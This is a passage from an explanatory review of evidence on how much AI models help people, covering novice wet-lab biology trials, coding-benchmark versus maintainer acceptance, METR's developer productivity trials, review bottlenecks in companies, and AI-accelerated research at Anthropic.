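Both studies compared beginners who had models with beginners who had the internet, and the models were largely the same, so a lack of biology knowledge in mid-2025 models can't fully explain the weak laboratory result. A right answer completes a task on a screen, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry it out. Benchmark questions also come already written up, like the doctors' cases in the Oxford trial, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to work out what to ask and may ask it badly. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly notes that benchmarks built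 on figures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result at the bench, from a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished, against one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. An expert helped anyone who was stuck, so the totals partly reflect that help. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable to o1 about one time in four.

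### Why better steps may not produce more finished results

Suppose a job has three steps, a beginner has a 40% chance of succeeding at each, and succeeding at one doesn't change the chance of succeeding at the others. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, which is close to the completion rates at Active Site. If a model raises the chance at each step to 56%, the chance of finishing rises to 17.6%. Multiplying the chance at each step by 1.4 therefore multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7.

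This arithmetic explains why so few people finish, and why one might expect help with single steps to raise the finishing rate by a larger factor than it raises success at each step. It doesn't hold when the steps depend on one another. At the opposite extreme, the same careful 40% of people succeed at all three steps and everyone else fails at all three, so 40% finish. If a model raises success at every step to 56%, and the same people again succeed at all three, then 56% finish. The finishing rate rises by a factor of 1.4, the same as the success rate at each step.

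In Active Site's results, successes on the three core tasks were far from independent. Multiplying the tasks' success rates gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the group with models, but the actual completion rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Multiplying only the rates for cloning and virus production, to allow for that rule, still gives just 2.2% and 2.8%. People who succeeded at one of those two tasks must therefore have been more likely than other participants to succeed at the other.

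A higher success rate at one step therefore leads to more finished results only if the extra successes go to people who can also do the other steps. In the internet group, nine people succeeded at virus production, and five of them completed the whole sequence. In the group with models, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only four completed the sequence. The extra successes mostly belonged to people who hadn't managed the cloning. That may be chance, given such small numbers, but it explains how a group can do better at two of three tasks and still finish less often.

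The hardest step also limits how many people can finish. Only 12 people with models completed the cloning, so no more than 12 could complete the sequence. When planning the study, the researchers assumed that models would raise success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%, but at cell culture only from 53% to 58%. On those assumptions, and with some correlation between cell culture and virus production, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Instead, the models helped most with cell culture, where beginners were already doing reasonably well, and apparently not at all with cloning.

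A deadline can also hide progress. Someone who is two steps further along when the eight weeks end counts as a failure, just like someone who never started. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, so time spent on one could keep them from finishing another.

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend a segmented design, in which people can attempt each part of a procedure even if they failed the part before. Everyone then contributes to the success rate for every part. Otherwise, a low success rate at a late step counts people who never reached it together with people who tried and failed. But separate success rates don't show how many people would complete all the parts in a row, so a segmented trial would also need an end-to-end test.

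### Was the problem hand skill or bad advice?

Some laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and can't easily put it into words. Recognizing healthy cells by eye is an example. If this is what beginners lack, even excellent written instructions from a model will not help them much.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Participants in both Active Site groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches more than reading about it. Participants who had the models also became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

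The results for single tasks fit less well. Cell culture relies heavily on tacit skill, and the researchers expected beginners to struggle with it, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. It also had the largest percentage-point gain from using models. The models apparently didn't help with cloning, although its first step, working out which pieces of DNA from a list belong together, can be done entirely on a screen. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

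*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined this failure more closely by comparing participants' conversations with the models to their lab notebooks. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the cloning task, and the original analysis had counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so it seemed that nearly everyone had a workable plan but most failed at the bench work.

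But many of those 56 people had requested several alternatives, with the right pieces among them. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of those 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded at the bench. Counting all 56 people would put the success rate at 21%.

The 41% success rate among people with a workable plan is probably too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the manual work. Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say the rate "could be as high as" 41%. If that rate held for all 60 people who requested materials, about 25 would have completed the cloning, roughly twice as many as did. Manual skill would still have been a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable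 plan failed.

Here, the model often gave the wrong answer and the novice had no good way of noticing, whereas in the Oxford medical trial the right condition was often on the screen and participants didn't use it. A vague question from the novice may have contributed to the error, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. An expert asking the same model might have got a better plan, and would certainly have been more likely to reject a bad one.

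### Did the models not help, or could the trial not tell?

There is a strong case that the models did not have the large effects people had predicted. The participants had eight weeks, free access to the best models of the time without safety filters, and four hours of training in how to use them. The number who finished was less than half of what even the superforecasters had expected. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check.

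Only nine people across both groups finished, which is the main reason not to read the result as "no effect". Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the comparison. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the internet group's completion rate, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would mean that about 12% of people with models finish instead of 6.6%.

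The trial rules out the difference in completion rates that the forecasters predicted, but not the ratio. Their medians of 27% and 12% are 15 points apart, far above the upper limit of 6.9 points. The ratio of those medians is 2.25, which is still just within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 because so few beginners finished without a model.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people finished it with AI models than without them. The calculation assumes that a person's results on different tasks are related and that the benefits of using AI models are similar across tasks, so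 good results in cell culture raise the estimate for the whole sequence.

That assumption is reasonable for an average across tasks but much harder to defend for cloning, where the transcripts show a specific reason why the models failed to help. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The 1.42 is a fair best guess for a typical laboratory task of this kind, but cubing it to predict completion of a three-task sequence would again assume that the tasks are independent, which is inconsistent with the trial's results.

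The results make a small benefit at single steps more likely than no benefit, and they are strong evidence against the very large effect that many experts expected. They don't show whether somewhat more people, or slightly fewer, would complete the whole sequence with a mid-2025 model. Righetti adds in a post for METR that a trial like this measures both the model and the participants' ability to use it, so practice alone might change the result.

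Newer models might also change the result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task, and they expect that a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. When Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again after the results, the median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. Unless newer models also helped with virus production, even perfect cloning results would have let at most 18% finish, because only 14 of the 77 people with models succeeded at virus production. That limit makes the forecasts less surprising, though they still look low if bad cloning advice was the main obstacle.

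## How much of a coding agent's benchmark score reaches the developer using it?

A developer using a coding agent has to check its work and fix whatever is wrong, but doesn't have to carry out instructions by hand as the novices at Active Site did. A benchmark score can overstate the agent's value because code that passes a test may not be good enough to use, and fixing it may take the developer as long as writing it without the agent.

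### What an automatic test leaves out

SWE-bench Verified, long one of the main benchmarks for coding agents, consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task comes from a real issue, such as a bug report. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from that time, and writes a change. Automatic tests then check whether the change works. In the actual project, a proposed change (a pull request) also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the developers who decide what to merge into the shared code.

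METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing the benchmark with being accepted by a project's maintainers. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human-written changes. They didn't know which changes came from people. The projects had merged all 47 human-written changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so some refusals reflect the reviewer's judgement more than any fault in the code.

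To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests (35 points without the adjustment). The standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the 24-point gap because it is calculated as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from only 47 human-written changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

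The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing changes didn't properly fix the issue. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. The Decoder's report on the study emphasizes that many refusals were for functional errors, not style. Functional errors are also more dangerous for a developer who relies on the tests, since the test results wouldn't reveal them.

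METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. This was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but METR is confident that there is a large difference. It is much less sure that maintainers' acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores.

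The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults, so it doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. Some maintainers may have recognized the old human changes, which would raise the 68% and make the adjusted gap too large. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

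The study also counted every change that failed the automatic tests as one maintainers would reject. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change, but it didn't choose the 27 at random. OpenAI has since reported flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including some whose tests were written for one particular fix and can reject other correct ones. If the tests often rejected valid changes, maintainers would accept a somewhat larger share of the models' changes than METR calculated.

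No developer was working with the agents, so the 24 points reflect the difference between the benchmark and the job, not operator loss. A developer who gets one of the refused changes can correct it or ask the agent to try again, and may well end up with code the project accepts. The important measure is then how long that takes.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for METR that measured how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks. The trial ran from February to June 2025, when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. Those models are now several generations old, so the trial is useful as evidence about early 2025 and as an example of how to measure productivity, but not as evidence about current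 agents.

Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They sent the finished work through the project's usual review and recorded their time, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for.

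In this design, each developer does some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, so differences in skill between developers matter less, and even 16 people can give a usable result. The tasks are also fixed before anyone knows whether AI is allowed, so an assistant can't make its user look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

The outcome was the percentage change in time:

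change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but by chance the developers had predicted that the tasks done with AI would be slightly harder. After adjusting for these predictions, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%), although almost everyone had expected it to save time.

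| Source of the figure | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

(The minutes are calculated from the published percentages.)

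The developers finished the trial believing that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The gap between that belief and the measured effect is better established than the slowdown itself, because even the most favourable end of the interval is a 2% increase in time. Their predictions correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the difference that AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

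### Why were the developers slower?

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time, and 74 tasks had recordings good enough to compare. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and old, averaging more than a million lines of code and ten years of development. The models lacked undocumented knowledge about the projects. Finally, the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer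 than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

A simple model shows how an assistant that often succeeds can still cost time. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and trying it with AI first costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer starts again by hand when it fails, the expected time is

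c + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T only if p is greater than c / T. With invented figures of 30 minutes for an attempt and 60 minutes by hand, the AI has to succeed more than half the time to save time on average. At a success rate of 44%, the expected time is about 64 minutes. A developer who knows the code well enough to do the same task in 40 minutes would need a success rate above 75%. The model is simplified, since a failed attempt may still contain useful code, and the trial's 44% refers to single suggestions, not whole tasks. But it shows why an AI with unreliable output can slow down an expert.

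It also explains how experts can get better results with an agent and still gain little from using it. Anthropic reports from its data on Claude Code, its coding agent, that sessions succeed more often when the user knows more about the field, although the difference between intermediate and expert users is modest. But experts also do better without the agent, so both J and H are higher, and the uplift can still be small or negative.

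Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. Cheating was rare, other statistical methods gave similar results, and developers mostly used the best models of the time. Developers who worked in a similar editor under both conditions still took 24% longer with AI, so unfamiliar software is an unlikely cause. Ten explanations remain open, including that developers used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, and that better elicitation would have made the models more reliable. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use, but much longer practice could still help. The researchers also say the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any subgroup.

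### How different could another trial be?

Other trials had found large benefits. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments with artificial coding tasks in which AI made developers 56% and 21% faster. One of those tasks was to write a very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in a model's training data. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three randomized trials in companies, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers with an assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers used it more and gained more.

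These results don't contradict the slowdown. The company trials covered developers with a wide range of experience and a simpler kind of tool. They also counted finished tasks, a number that can rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with a substantial speed-up on new, small projects or in unfamiliar code.

The interval from 2% to 39% covers only the uncertainty within one trial, with its particular kind of developer, project and tool. A later reanalysis estimated how much a new trial's result might differ, using the typical variation between trials in collections of medical and economic experiments. If trials of AI coding tools vary as much as those do, another one could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no improvement in the models. Depending on the assumptions, the reanalysis put the probability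 that the average effect across such trials was a slowdown between 66% and 79%.

A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so that range depends mostly on the figures borrowed from medicine, which may be a poor guide to coding tools. Still, some allowance for variation is clearly better than none, and with any reasonable allowance the 2025 trial can't establish that early-2025 AI slowed developers in general. It provides much stronger evidence of a slowdown for the kind of developers and projects it studied.

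### The repeat trial and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026, it had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories (METR, 2026). Ten developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some small or recently started.

With AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these results suggest a modest speed-up, but neither excludes a small slowdown. Mainly because of conversations with participants, METR believes that developers in early 2026 were faster with AI than those in early 2025. It considers the trial's data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

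The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because the trial would have required them to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

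Randomization can't correct this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before the tasks were randomly assigned. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the first 60, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out would make working without AI look faster than it was.

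METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit. The size of the bias is harder to judge because it depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial is a reason to doubt that they can. TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The predictions therefore seem to be only modestly informative.

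TFD also makes a rough adjustment for the missing tasks and developers. It assumes that half of all tasks and developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble the most favourable cases in the sample, including the developer with the largest estimated speed-up, 25%. The adjusted speed-up is 20%. TFD gives no intervals and deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, so the 20% is not a best guess. It is not an upper limit either, because the people who refused to take part may gain more than anyone who agreed to. But concluding from these data that AI doubles speed would require assuming that the missing developers and tasks are very unlike the ones METR observed.

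Running agents in parallel also complicates measuring a developer's time, because the developer can work on something else while an agent completes a task. If three agents each run for an hour at the same time and the developer reports an hour for every task, the total is three hours when only one has passed. If the developer reports only the minutes spent typing and checking, the total omits the effort of switching between tasks. Some participants told METR that they found it hard to report their time for this reason. Some also said that they chose different kinds of work when they had agents, or produced code of different quality, so comparing time alone may not compare the same work.

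### What transcripts and surveys add

Since fewer developers are willing to work without AI, METR has also tried methods that don't require them to. In METR's *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. Deng divided that estimate by the time the person spent, which she measured by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message.

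By this method, the staff were about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the work they did with Claude Code. The person with the largest speedup also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main agents on active days, while everyone else averaged 1.5 or fewer. Deng suggests that trials of one task at a time may miss part of the benefit for people who run several agents at once.

Deng treats the figures as a soft upper bound, for several reasons. People choose tasks where they expect AI to be useful, and they spend part of the day on other work. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding and no faster during four hours of meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall. In a check of 34 transcripts, the model's time estimates were usually longer than people's. When Deng asked several staff for their own estimates of the speed-up, all of them gave lower figures than the transcript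 method did.

AI also changes which tasks people do. One staff member examined eight pull requests and found that the equivalent of three and a half were work they would not have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. A tool built in one hour instead of ten counts as a tenfold speed-up in the transcripts, even if nobody would have spent ten hours on it.

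For this reason, METR tried to separate speed from value in its survey of technical workers (2026), published in May. Between February and April, 349 people responded, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. The 18% time saving in the repeat trial means working about 1.2 times as fast, and the favourable end of its interval means 1.6 times.

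The survey covered slightly newer tools and included people who might have refused to join a trial, so it could reflect gains that the trial missed. But only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were slower with AI and didn't notice. METR's employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the work, it was confident that the respondent had overstated the gain.

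Informal polls at Anthropic produced a still larger figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says employees using the company's best internal model in October 2026 reported being around 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 times as the maximum instead. METR reviewed the polls and considered them very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

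The amount of code people merge is a more objective measure, but not necessarily a better one. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, infers from standard economic models that coding agents more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The inference depends on a line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025. In the 2025 trial, tasks done with AI contained 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work, yet took longer to finish. More code can also give colleagues more to review, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, find that review becomes a bottleneck when companies adopt agents.

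Comparing two AI models on a fixed task avoids the measurement problems caused by longer code and by developers' reluctance to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted this design and found that people using Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those using Claude Opus 4.6. The design measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

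## Do individual gains reach the output of a whole organisation?

Writing code is only part of what a software company does. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, fit it into the product and persuade customers to use it. When AI speeds up coding, these other tasks limit how much the company gains.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and doesn't affect the rest. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) for the unaffected part and s/k for the faster part, so

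overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 60% of the time on a job and AI makes it ten times faster, the job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it is about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the job would be only 2.5 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
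| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run on several processors at once. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to AI research and predicts slower progress than AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI speeds up its own development.

The formula holds only if each finished product needs the same mix of work as before, the parts happen one after another, and AI doesn't add to the work it leaves to people. An agent can run while its user does something else, which makes the true speed-up larger than the formula gives. But if agents' code takes longer to review, so that the other 40% of the work grows to 48% of the original total, the speed-up in the example falls from 2.2 to 1.9.

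People also change what they work on, which makes the gain hard to define. Suppose a developer used to spend 60 hours coding and 40 hours on everything else, and keeps dividing their time that way after coding becomes ten times faster. They now write code that would once have taken 600 hours, so 100 hours of work produce what used to take 640, an apparent speed-up of 6.4. But nobody would have spent 600 hours on that code before, so much of it is probably worth less than the time it would have taken. The developer could have had a gain of 2.2 by producing the same mix of work as before, so if they choose sensibly, the gain in value is between 2.2 and 6.4. For the organisation, it may be lower than 2.2 if the additional code mainly lengthens a colleague's review queue.

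### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests each within twelve months. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

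In April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally. Their preferred estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46.

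The direction of that effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later, as use accumulated, but anyone who writes more code for other reasons will also accumulate more AI-written code. Estimates of the average effect of adoption run from about 14% to 42% depending on the method. The two methods designed for cases where people adopt at different times gave low estimates that chance could explain, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

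Developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer pull requests may not achieve more, however, because AI often writes longer code for the same job. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. The gain was concentrated in code repositories created since 2022, where adoption raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits the slowdown METR found in 2025 among developers working on mature projects.

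The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. By the formula, this should have limited the total. People did review more pull requests, but the company handled most of the increase with automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

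The company therefore met its target partly by letting more pull requests skip human review, the slow step. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would detect a sudden drop in quality, but not code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author.

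Human review is also limited in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

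### More code without as much more software

He and colleagues had no data on what the merged code was worth to customers. Chen and Stratton came closer by comparing more than 700 software companies before and after each adopted AI tools. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after companies introduced agents. But the rate at which teams completed whole features, according to their task-tracking software, didn't change significantly. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* says Chen and Stratton also found no change in the size or complexity of tasks, which suggests that teams weren't completing larger features at the same rate.

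Most of the evidence in this study suggests that review is the obstacle. The average time between submitting a pull request and merging it grew by 49%. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often and left 35% more comments, even though companies assigned 14% more of their staff to reviewing. If companies merge pull requests about as fast as developers submit them, the number open at any moment is the submission rate multiplied by the average wait, so it would have grown by roughly 80% (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if agents start writing code that needs less checking, but they saw no such improvement in data up to March 2026.

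Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI on coding, software releases and downloads. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. According to Infobae, the data covered more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, and the gap between code and published software was wider for more autonomous tools. The researchers attribute the gap to a human "weak link" in the production chain.

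Review probably doesn't fully explain why individual gains shrink before release. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* covers what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with more than 100,000 developers. For agents that edit code alongside the developer, lines of code increased by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The largest drop comes between writing lines and submitting pull requests, before any colleague has looked at the code. Some of the extra lines were probably padding, discarded drafts or parts of larger pull requests. Review, testing and integration would matter at the next stage, where the increase falls from 65% to 20%.

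The missing downloads suggest a limit outside the company. Users need only so much new software, and publishing more versions of a program doesn't by itself bring it more users. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since an update can benefit existing users without attracting new ones. Still, a company that sells software can't expect 30% more releases to bring in 30% more revenue.

### AI research at Anthropic

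An AI company trying to make a more capable model is not limited by demand in this way. Its researchers also use the product they are improving, so gains could in principle compound. METR published the most extensive outside study of this on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

METR measured Anthropic's output with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae notes that this estimate is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because it includes unreleased models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise METR.

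Anthropic's staff reported a far larger gain in their own productivity. In informal polls, they put it at 12-fold, double what they had reported a few months earlier when they were using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

The two numbers could differ even if both were accurate. The 12 is how many times more productive people felt in their own work, while the 1.9 compares how fast the company's models improved in two periods. By the bottleneck formula, if AI makes about 52% of the company's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole gets 1.9 times faster. People may also have counted work they would never have done without AI, which would raise the 12, as it did the 6.4 in the earlier example.

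Faster research also doesn't produce proportionally faster progress. Researchers share limited computing power for experiments and usually try their most promising ideas first, so a team that tests 12 times as many ideas will probably learn less than 12 times as much. The staff could therefore be right about their own work despite the 1.9, but the 12 isn't a reason to think that Anthropic's models are improving 12 times as fast.

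METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and it had doubted such self-reports before. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) concluded that an employee survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing, and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

The 1.9 is a better measurement, but it also depends on several assumptions. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. Because the index is built from benchmarks, it shows faster growth in the scores of models working alone, but not necessarily in what users get from them. METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster. But METR says its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

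A new technique can also speed up progress without any help from AI assistants. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models first appeared in late 2024, well before October 2025, so their arrival alone doesn't explain the later rise at Anthropic.

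METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, with great uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. An 80% share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 suggests that AI assistance alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

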